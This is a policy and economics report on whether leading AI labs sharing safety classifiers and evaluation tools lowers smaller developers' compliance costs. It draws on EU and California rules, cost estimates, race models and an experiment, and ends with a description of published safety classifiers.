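# Sharing AI safety tools to lower challengers' cost of compliance

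## Challengers, safety norms and what compliance costs

The companies that build the most capable AI models also build tools for releasing them safely. They train classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers, write tests for dangerous skills such as planning a cyberattack, mark generated text and images so that software can recognise them later, and develop tools for examining what goes on inside a model. They keep some of these tools to themselves, share others with a few partners, and publish the rest for free. The economic case for publishing is that a company with a large safety staff pays once to develop a tool, and smaller rivals that get it free can then adopt the same safety practices for much less money.

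A leader is a developer at or near the most capable models, with its own safety staff and tools. A challenger is a developer behind the leaders, or a new entrant, that competes with them for users, talent or capital. Safety grades match this division only loosely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, most recently gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which is the source of those grades, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. Neither company is poor, so the cost of safety work probably doesn't fully explain a challenger's rank. Mistral came last although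 it is based in the region with the most developed AI safety law.

### What the norms require

A safety norm is a practice that leading developers say every frontier developer should follow, a frontier developer being one whose models are among the most capable of their day. The European Union has produced one of the most detailed written versions. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different purposes, and heavier duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they meet these duties. Under its Safety and Security chapter, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces it, a signatory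 takes on these practices among others:

- The developer adopts a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and reassesses it at least once a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.
- Before release it tests the model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
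- It installs safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them. Filters on inputs and outputs count, as do training the model to refuse and opening access in stages.
- It has independent outsiders evaluate the model too, or justifies an exception. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this clause as a response to long-standing worries about companies that mark their own work.
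- It reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office: within two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

California enacted a shorter list of requirements in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, summarises them as published frameworks, assessments of catastrophic risk, transparency reports and a state system for reporting incidents. The deadline for an incident report is 15 days, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

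Laws and codes count as norms in the sense above only to the extent that leaders endorse their contents, and those endorsements have shifted. Leaders have recently asked for more outside evaluation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for external evaluators with "employee-like access" and for common safety standards, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay and that critics called the informal agreement a cartel. But the reviewers whose grades Axios reported found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the European chapter goes "far beyond current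 industry practices"; if that is right, a challenger that only matched the leaders' current practices would still fall short of the Code.

Signatories must run evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which, under the Code's glossary, goes beyond best practice. A leader that publishes a better test makes testing cheaper for challengers that have signed the Code, but it may also raise the standard they have to meet.

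Few challengers fall under the heavier rules. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. Other providers of general-purpose models have the three basic duties listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. California's law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Code, a signatory owes no security measures for a model weaker than one anybody can already download, and small firms may file less detailed reports. Following a safety norm is therefore largely voluntary for most challengers, so cost affects their decision more than it would if the norm were a legal duty.

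### Tooling, running, and waiting

The cost of compliance is everything a developer gives up by following a safety norm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions a similar but looser idea, the theory of a "safety tax", which holds that safe AI costs much more to produce than accident-prone AI. A single tax rate would not show which costs a gift of tools removes and which it leaves unchanged. This report therefore divides the cost of compliance into three parts: tooling cost, running cost, and delay and refusals.

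Tooling cost is the one-off expense of building or buying the classifiers, tests and expertise that a norm requires, and it is the compliance cost that sharing lowers most. For example, to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, someone with laboratory knowledge has to write the tasks, an engineer has to build the software that runs and scores them, and another specialist has to check that a high score indicates that the model would help. Hardly any of this work depends on which model is tested, so a published suite can spare a challenger most of it. The challenger still needs people who know how to use the suite. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a costing exercise by a nonprofit, took its salary for a red-teamer, a specialist who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, from an Anthropic job advertisement and assumed €424,906 a year.

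Running cost is the continuing expense of computation, reviewers and maintenance once the tools exist. A company that screens conversations with a classifier pays to run it on every conversation for as long as it sells the model. A signatory of the Code also monitors its models after release, sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable ones at least every six months (with some exceptions), and needs staff who can write up an incident within two days. A free tool saves little of this, because each challenger serves its own users on machines it owns or rents. A leader can reduce this cost slightly by publishing a smaller classifier that needs less computing or by updating the shared tool when new attacks appear.

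A developer loses revenue and competitive position when it delays a release or its model declines requests. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and then assess it again. The Future Society assumed that the extra evaluation alone would take a team three months for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and 5.3 months for one trained with 10²⁶. Some of that work can overlap with development, so it need not delay the launch by the full amount.

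Any delay in releasing a model is expensive because models lose value quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a developer could spend single-digit millions of dollars in 2026 to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. If the cost fell tenfold over those three years, it fell by an average of about 17 percent per quarter. That rate is a crude proxy for the revenue a challenger loses by delaying the release of a finished model by three months.

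Refusals lose customers less visibly. A filter against biological weapons that also blocks vaccine researchers sends them to a rival. The Code's drafters acknowledged that reducing biosecurity risk while keeping useful biomedical abilities takes more technical effort than a blunter method. A leader that has already made this effort can share a precise classifier, so that challengers wrongly refuse fewer requests. A ready-to-run test suite can also shorten the wait before launch. Shared tools lower this part of the cost only in these two ways. They don't recover business lost when the model correctly refuses a paying customer, or when the tests give good reason to delay a launch.

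### What a whole programme costs

No leader appears to have published the full cost of its safety programme or the share of its budget spent on it. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staff numbers instead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the full text in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people in full-time safety work among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this number "materially understates" the staff who work on reducing risk, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three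 offered a better one.

Such counts depend heavily on definitions. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people with generic job titles. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which covers only technical safety research, lists 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The nearest public figure for budgets may be OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research under a new team, which it dissolved within a year.

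*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* points out that the Code contains no cost figure, and no official estimate for the general-purpose duties in their final form appears to exist. The Future Society estimated the cost of the European duties in December 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, using the strictest draft then under consideration, the European Parliament's Article 28b. For each model, it added up the cost of internal evaluations by a team of five, an external evaluation, and technical documentation with a quality management system (the internal procedures that ensure and record compliance). It then compared the sum with the total investment in the model, which covers chips, other hardware, energy and a year of labour.

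| Training compute (operations) | Total investment per model | Compliance cost, sum of the three items | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | €456.5 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules, so it had an interest in a low estimate, although it assumed high salaries and a demanding draft to guard against accusations of bias. The pattern in the table is more useful than the level. A hundredfold increase in computing raises the cost of compliance by only about 70 percent, so it is close to a fixed cost and weighs most on the developers that spend least. At 10²⁴ operations, the documentation and quality system cost about €360,000,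 roughly the same as the internal evaluations. If the estimate is right, published templates for the paperwork could therefore save a small developer about as much as published tests.

The same calculation is of little use for estimating the costs of a developer that starts from nothing. It assumes that every affected company already does red-teaming, and counts only the five-person team that a leader would add to an existing programme. It also leaves out the computing for classifiers in daily use and any revenue lost to delay. One can only guess at the cost of the programme itself. At the salaries in the analysis, from €200,000 to €424,906, the 119 people whom Glass.ai counted at Anthropic would cost between €24 million and €51 million a year in pay alone. A challenger does not need all of them, but the gap between that range and €0.82 million roughly indicates the costs that free tools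 could help reduce.

Falling training costs widen the disparity. Training programmes at the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates collected in *Sovereign by necessity?*, while a challenger that settles for reproducing a 2023 model can spend single-digit millions. A €1 million compliance bill would equal a fifth of the cost of a €5 million training run. The comparison is loose, because The Future Society's denominator includes chip purchases, but it shows how a sum that a leader would hardly notice can be a significant expense for a smaller company.

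Larger percentages also appear in debates about the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to €400,000 per system or model and up to 17 percent added to development costs. These estimates cover AI systems and models in general and do not isolate the duties on general-purpose models. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated the cost of a high-risk system, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring, at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. Neither set of estimates transfers to a frontier model, but the German one suggests that starting up can cost several times as much as a year of upkeep. That pattern would favour sharing if it also held for frontier safety work, but nobody has published numbers that would settle whether it does.

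### Public goods and club goods

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people can be excluded from using them. A public good, such as street lighting, is open to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reviews the theory of public goods, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1954. A club good, such as a streaming service, can be used by many people at once, but non-members can be excluded.

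A safety classifier whose parameters anyone may download and run is close to a public good. A challenger in Paris can use it without slowing down a challenger in Shenzhen, and a leader that releases it cannot recall the copies. Reports of new attacks that circulate only among the members of an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, are a club good. One more reader takes nothing from the others, but the members decide who can read the reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon run a second club, since The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan a standards body without government oversight for late 2026 or early 2027. Even a free tool is a club good if it runs only on a leader's servers, because the leader can close a user's account.

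There are theoretical reasons to expect too little investment in both safety research and the safety of AI systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that companies probably undersupply exploratory safety research, because safety research has high upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to others. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) treats the safety of AI systems as a public good, because people benefit from a safe system whether or not they paid for it. Each developer therefore has an incentive to free-ride on others' safety work. The paper concedes that this depends on how buyers respond to safety, since a developer whose customers pay extra for a safe product gets some of the benefit back.

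The two arguments concern different goods, and sharing tools addresses only one of them. When a leader publishes a classifier, challengers that lack one can use it. But a challenger that does so still pays for the computing and loses the business it refuses, while the public gets most of the added safety. The challenger therefore still has a reason to free-ride, though a weaker one, and whether it does so depends on how it weighs the remaining costs against what it gains from complying.

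### Two explanations for the sharing

If companies tend to undersupply safety research, it is unclear why one would pay for it and then give the results to its competitors. One hypothesis is that sharing draws new entrants into safety norms. On this account, a free tool removes most of the tooling cost, so some challengers adopt a norm they could not afford before, and as more of them do, customers and investors start to question those that have not. The Code partly reflects this reasoning when it commends "collaborative efficiency" and gives the sharing of evaluation methods and infrastructure as an example. The hypothesis depends on uptake, which means that challengers use a shared tool or norm in their own release decisions, rather than only downloading the tool or praising it in public.

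The rival hypothesis is that sharing mainly serves the leaders' reputation. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried that corporate and government enthusiasm for safety would give exploitative and harmful AI "a veneer of safety". In the column that Mint carried, Olson attributed the companies' grand statements about human welfare to attempts to claim the moral high ground over rivals. Both were writing about safety talk in general rather than free tools, so they suggest a motive but offer no direct evidence. A leader may also want help with its own compliance, since the Code lists offering tools to other actors as an example of a safety mitigation, and a signatory could cite a release when documenting its compliance. If the reputation hypothesis is right, the leader gains favor with regulators, recruits and customers around the time of the announcement, whether or not any challenger ever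 runs the software.

The same release can support both hypotheses. Suppose a leader publishes a classifier in March and gets a week of favourable coverage, and in September a challenger delays a launch because the classifier let through too many dangerous requests in its tests. The release would have had both effects even if the leader had wanted only publicity, so motive is a poor guide to effect. The hypotheses differ over the releases that no challenger uses in this way, and over what share of all releases they make up.

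## Predicting whether cheaper safety makes a challenger safer

A free tool lowers one part of a challenger's cost of compliance, so its effect depends on how large the other parts are. Let B be the benefit that a challenger expects from following a safety norm: customers who pay more for a safer product, fines and lawsuits it avoids, investors and recruits who would otherwise stay away. Let T be its tooling cost, R its running cost, and D what it loses through delay and refusals, all added up over the life of one model. A challenger that wants to make money complies when

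B > T + R + D

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | T | R | D | Total cost | B | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 35 | No |
| A leader shares its tools | 4 | 10 | 20 | 34 | 35 | Yes |
| No sharing, costlier delay | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 35 | No |
| A leader shares its tools, costlier delay | 4 | 10 | 40 | 54 | 35 | No |

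Tooling cost falls to 4 rather than zero because the challenger still pays engineers to fit the tool to its own model. With the gift, this challenger complies only if D is below 21, so the gift is just enough to change the decision when D is 20, but not when D is 40.

Sharing changes the decision only of challengers whose B lies between the new total and the old, here 34 and 50. A challenger with a B of 60 would have complied anyway and saves $16 million, while one with a B of 20 ignores the norm either way. The effect of a release therefore depends on how many challengers fall in that range. If 100 challengers had benefits spread evenly from 0 to 100, the release would add 16 to the 50 that already complied, but if all of them expected to gain less than 30, it would add none. There appears to be no public estimate of B for any real challenger.

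B can also change as other companies comply. It rises for the holdouts if customers start to avoid them, but a company that complied to stand out gains less when everyone else does the same. The first effect would let sharing spread beyond the original band and the second would shrink the band. It is hard to predict which effect is larger.

### When safer releases become more frequent

A challenger that complies may still be no less dangerous over a whole year if it releases more often. Economists call it a rebound when people respond to a more efficient technology by using it more, as when the owner of a more economical car drives further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shared tool halves the risk of a serious accident from 2 percent per release to 1 percent, and that the challenger, now able to launch more easily, goes from two releases a year to five. If the risks are independent,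 the chance of at least one accident in a year rises from 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 percent, to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.90 percent. The challenger would break even at about four releases, with a yearly risk of 3.94 percent. As a rule of thumb, when risks are small, halving the risk per release lowers the yearly risk only if the number of releases less than doubles.

Some gifts are more likely than others to cause a rebound. Cutting the one-off tooling cost does little to make the fifth release of the year cheaper, whereas running costs and delay recur with every release. A ready-made test suite that saves a month on each launch makes extra launches more attractive. The gifts that reduce D, which the worked example suggests are the most persuasive, are therefore also the most likely to be offset by extra releases. If free tools bring in a new company that would otherwise have released nothing, they can only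 raise its yearly risk above zero, although society may gain from the competition.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a related problem among rival states. They found that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing safety tools that also help it catch up could therefore lead one more state to use a dangerous technology, even if that state handles it more carefully than it would have without the tools.

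### Lost money and lost speed

D is fixed in the decision rule, but how much a developer loses by waiting depends on what the others do. It loses little from a three-month delay if all its rivals wait too. Game-theoretic models account for this by having each developer choose its safety level knowing that the others are choosing theirs.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later literature builds on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e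 is the "enmity" between teams. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, with µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The risk is lower when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and is 50 percent for two teams. Because the winner takes more risk when its lead is narrow, a shared tool that raised a challenger's capability as well as its safety would put pressure on the leader to take more risk.

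This model leaves out money and counts only the speed lost to safety, which corresponds to D, so a gift that cut T alone would change nothing. A small extension, which Armstrong and colleagues did not make, shows what cutting D could do. If each unit of safety takes away half a unit of speed instead of one, the winner's safety level doubles to 2Δ/e, again up to 1, and the average risk for two teams falls from 67 to 42 percent. Reducing the stakes works the same way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. In the most favourable case, where companies value the donations as highly as winning, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity and so has the same effect as halving the speed lost per unit of safety.

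Another family of models treats the monetary cost of safety separately from the loss of speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that follows safety procedures pays a cost and also moves more slowly than one that ignores them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates this model and the conditions under which carelessness spreads as companies copy their more successful rivals. Those conditions depend on whether the race is short or long.

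In a short race, the final prize is far larger than what companies earn along the way. Let v be the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one, and let the risk be the chance that a developer that skips every precaution loses all its gains. Developers as a group do better by being careful once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/v, but carelessness keeps spreading until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3v). If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, carelessness therefore spreads at any risk between 33 and 78 percent, even though the group would do better by being careful. Neither formula includes the money cost of safety, because it is trivial next to the prize. Even a tool that saved careful developers enough time to lower v to 1.25 would reduce the upper limit only to 73 percent, since the faster developer still takes the whole prize however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and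 Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads in performance make victory much more likely.

In a long race, companies live on what they earn each round, and here the money cost matters a great deal. If nobody can detect careless development, carefulness starts to spread once the risk exceeds

[4c(v + 1) + 2b(v − 1)] / [b(1 + 3v)]

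where c is the cost of safety per round and b is the income that the developers share per round. Cimpeanu and colleagues use c = 1 and b = 4. With v at 1.5, those values put the threshold at 64 percent. If shared tools cut c to 0.2, the same proportional fall as from 20 to 4 in the worked example, the threshold drops to 27 percent. Cheap tools should therefore have more influence on a challenger that sells models to banks and hospitals year after year than on one that raises capital on the promise of reaching some decisive breakthrough first.

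### Which developer to help

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) asked whose costs a sponsor should lower, which is closer to the question facing a leader with safety tools to share. In their model, each developer buys computing capacity and divides it between performance and safety. The developer with better performance is more likely to win. Each output grows as a power of the computing devoted to it, with exponent β for performance and α for safety. A third parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance improves.

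Cheaper computing for everybody reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β, but nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the computing doubles the output. In that case, if θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 percent, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra precautions remove. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19 percent.

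A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it no longer needs to race. A moderate subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, a moderate subsidy usually does less damage if it goes to the more productive developer, because helping the less productive one narrows the gap between them and intensifies the race. In one example, where the subsidised developer pays half price, the best policy at the highest values of θ is to subsidise nobody. This weakens the case for sharing safety tools with challengers, because sharing mainly helps the developers that are behind.

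Helping the more careful developer isn't always right either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the developer that thinks safety is difficult works reliably when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but not when their views are closer. If the developers differ instead in how much they would lose from a disaster, helping the one with less to lose is often better, because it responds most strongly to competitive pressure, which the subsidy relieves.

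These results only partly apply to safety tools. A developer can use a cheaper chip to train a stronger AI system, whereas a classifier that screens for weapons recipes does little to improve performance. In the model, sharing a tool would raise productivity in safety work rather than make computing cheaper, and none of the four main claims covers that change. The model also has a fixed set of developers, so it cannot represent the new entrants that sharing is meant to attract. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model at many chosen settings, which is good evidence about the model but not a proof.

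The problem of diverted help still applies to challengers that would have complied without the gift. In the worked example, a company with a B of 60 would have paid $20 million for tools anyway, so the gift frees $16 million that it can spend on training. A company with a B of 35, by contrast, spent nothing on compliance before the gift and bears $34 million in costs afterwards. The result about cheap computing is therefore a reasonable warning about challengers that already comply, but a poor guide to those that comply only because of a gift.

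### Sharing in exchange for leaving the race

Leaders normally share free tools without conditions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models what happens when they attach one. Two states compete over many periods to reach transformative AI, and some discoveries along the way cause accidents that harm both. The leader can offer to share some of its other discoveries if the lagging state gives up the dangerous line of research. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to seek the bomb.

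Such a bargain can hold without a court to enforce it, even where cash payments fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the other side can no longer threaten to catch up, and the other side, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the recipient can take the money and resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the recipient close enough to re-enter the race if the leader breaks the agreement, and that threat deters the leader from breaking it. The bargain can survive even when neither side can fully monitor the other.

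According to *The IAEA Solution*, rivals for a large prize can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. When early advances bring little benefit by themselves, a leader can persuade a rival to stay out if the rival is far enough behind. But if early advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the rival must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal.

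This bargain would be difficult for AI companies. The leader in the model gives away technical discoveries that are valuable in themselves, but a challenger is unlikely to abandon its main product in exchange for a classifier. An agreement between companies not to compete would also raise problems under competition law. If anyone can download a tool, sharing it gives the leader no leverage over the recipient. The leader can keep asking for something in return only if it provides a continuing benefit, such as updates or reports of new attacks. Stafford and Trager did not model spending on safety, although they note that a developer under less competitive pressure would have less reason to economise on it.

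### Faster safety research and the temptation to race

Sharing might also work by raising the general level of safety knowledge, whether or not any particular challenger changes its plans. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a model suited to this possibility. Two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their capabilities, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate g, more slowly than a firm's capability grows at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unless a disaster occurs, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

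Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always race, with what they call pacing, in which the firm in front races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the danger above the threshold is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

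Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that keep to the safe speed give up less growth. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms advance at full speed, and the danger above the threshold is constant. Two firms level with the threshold do at least as well by keeping pace with it forever as by racing forever if the yearly rate of disaster is at least (1 − g) × 10 percent. That minimum is 5 percent when g is 0.5 and 2 percent when g is 0.8.

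The racing equilibrium still exists even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. A firm that expects its rival to race gains little by pausing alone, since the rival pushes the frontier into danger anyway and takes some of the pausing firm's profits. Better safety research also doesn't slow challengers in the model. Even under pacing, the firm that is behind always races, and only the leader waits. The challenger's racing is harmless in the model until it catches up, because all the danger comes from the frontier, but in reality a weaker AI system with poor safeguards can do harm too. The model also takes the rate g as given, so the firms never decide whether to fund, publish or use a safety tool, and treating a shared tool as an increase in g is an interpretation. A long delay between building an AI system and deploying it weakens pacing further, because a firm can build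 up a secret lead before its rival responds.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for the same problem. Three labs race while AI increasingly automates AI research, and the scenario sets the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent when each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing to safety. Requiring every lab to devote 25 percent lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on the speed of research lowers it to 4.1 percent. The levels mean little because the 75 percent is an input taken from a scenario, but the ranking of the two policies follows from how the contest works. More safety effort makes each step less dangerous but doesn't reduce what a lab gains by going faster.

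In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its *capability* findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. Leaders that publish safety tools but keep their training methods secret are still competing to get ahead. Gan concedes that real open releases fall well short of his ideal case, since they come late, omit some research and reach foreign rivals.

### People who fall behind

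Theorists assume that developers calculate their best response, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through an online panel and paired them as rival technology companies. The pairs played a short version of the race that separates safety's financial cost from its effect on speed. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. They could see each other's past choices and positions. The game had a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, while a single round paid at most 2.4 units. But a winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending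 on the group. Playing Unsafe less often reduced that chance proportionally.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Both preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent and 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time.

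The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step a player was behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of that player choosing Unsafe next. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that means the chance of choosing Unsafe rises from 50 to about 57 percent. The result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's opening move (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without that control). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

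The opponent's last move was a better predictor. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player who had just chosen Safe had 83 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either move would then choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time. But in the preregistered regression, neither the opponent's move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) was significant at the usual 5 percent level, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

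The experiment gives modest support to the idea that, for challengers, visible conduct matters more than rank. A challenger that sees leaders weaken their own commitments, as the *AI Safety Index* found four of them doing, may do the same whatever tools the leaders share. The experiment did not test cheaper safety, but its payoffs allow a rough calculation. A player pays one unit for each Safe choice. Without that cost, a Safe player facing a Safe opponent would earn 2 units a round instead of 1, but an Unsafe player would still earn 2.4 and move faster. The players were also panel members playing for £2, with no customers or regulators to answer to, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company's board would act.

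Simulated players don't yet provide the missing evidence. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and found no common strategy. Some models could state the rules but still fail to track the state of the race, and rewording the game could change how they played.

### Where sharing should and should not work

Sharing should work best on a challenger whose largest compliance cost is tooling and that already has some reason to comply, such as corporate customers that ask about safety. Small developers are good candidates, since The Future Society's estimates suggest that compliance is close to a fixed cost. Sharing should work better still if the challenger's income comes from current sales, if its rivals visibly follow the norm, and if something other than safety work, such as the cost of training, limits how often it can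 release a model.

A gift should do little for a challenger whose customers don't care about safety, because a B near zero cannot cover even the running cost. It should also fail with a challenger that believes it is close to a decisive lead, because a month's delay matters more to it than any saving on tools. The gift could backfire if the tool makes each launch faster and nothing else limits the number of releases, or if a challenger that already complied uses the savings to race faster.

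Some challengers that would not comply if given only free tools may comply if there is also a rule. In the earlier case, D is 40 and the total after sharing is 54. If half of D is business lost to rivals that launch first, a rule making the challenger and its rivals all wait for the same tests would cut D to 20. The rule alone would leave the total at 50, still too high for a challenger with a B of 35. With the free tools as well, the total would be 34, and the challenger would comply.

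## Releasing a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or not under a written policy. A challenger that builds one has to write the policy, collect text that breaks it, label the examples and train a model on them. Alibaba's Qwen team used 1.19 million labelled examples for its classifier, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). A published classifier spares a challenger most of this work. How much remains depends on how the classifier works, how many mistakes it makes, and whether it covers the harms that safety norms address.

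### Learning fixed categories from examples

Meta's Llama Guard line and Google's ShieldGemma are trained on labelled examples to detect a fixed list of harms. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the company began Llama Guard 4 with 14 categories of harm, most of them based on a list from the industry consortium MLCommons. It cut one of its general models down to 12 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics processor, and trained the result to classify content. A developer gives the classifier a prompt, with or without the model's answer, and it outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories the text falls under. It also accepts images.

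OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that some classifiers trained on examples never receive a written policy and have to infer the rules. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma receive a short statement of the rules along with the text they classify, but they learned what counts as a violation from examples labelled under their makers' definitions. A developer that wants very different rules may therefore have to retrain them. For instance, Llama Guard 4 treats specialised medical, legal and financial advice as a hazard. A challenger that sells an assistant to clinics could ignore that category, but the classifier would then not help it tell sound medical answers from dangerous ones.

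### Reading the policy at run time

OpenAI released the alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Its two models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, allows commercial use. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active.

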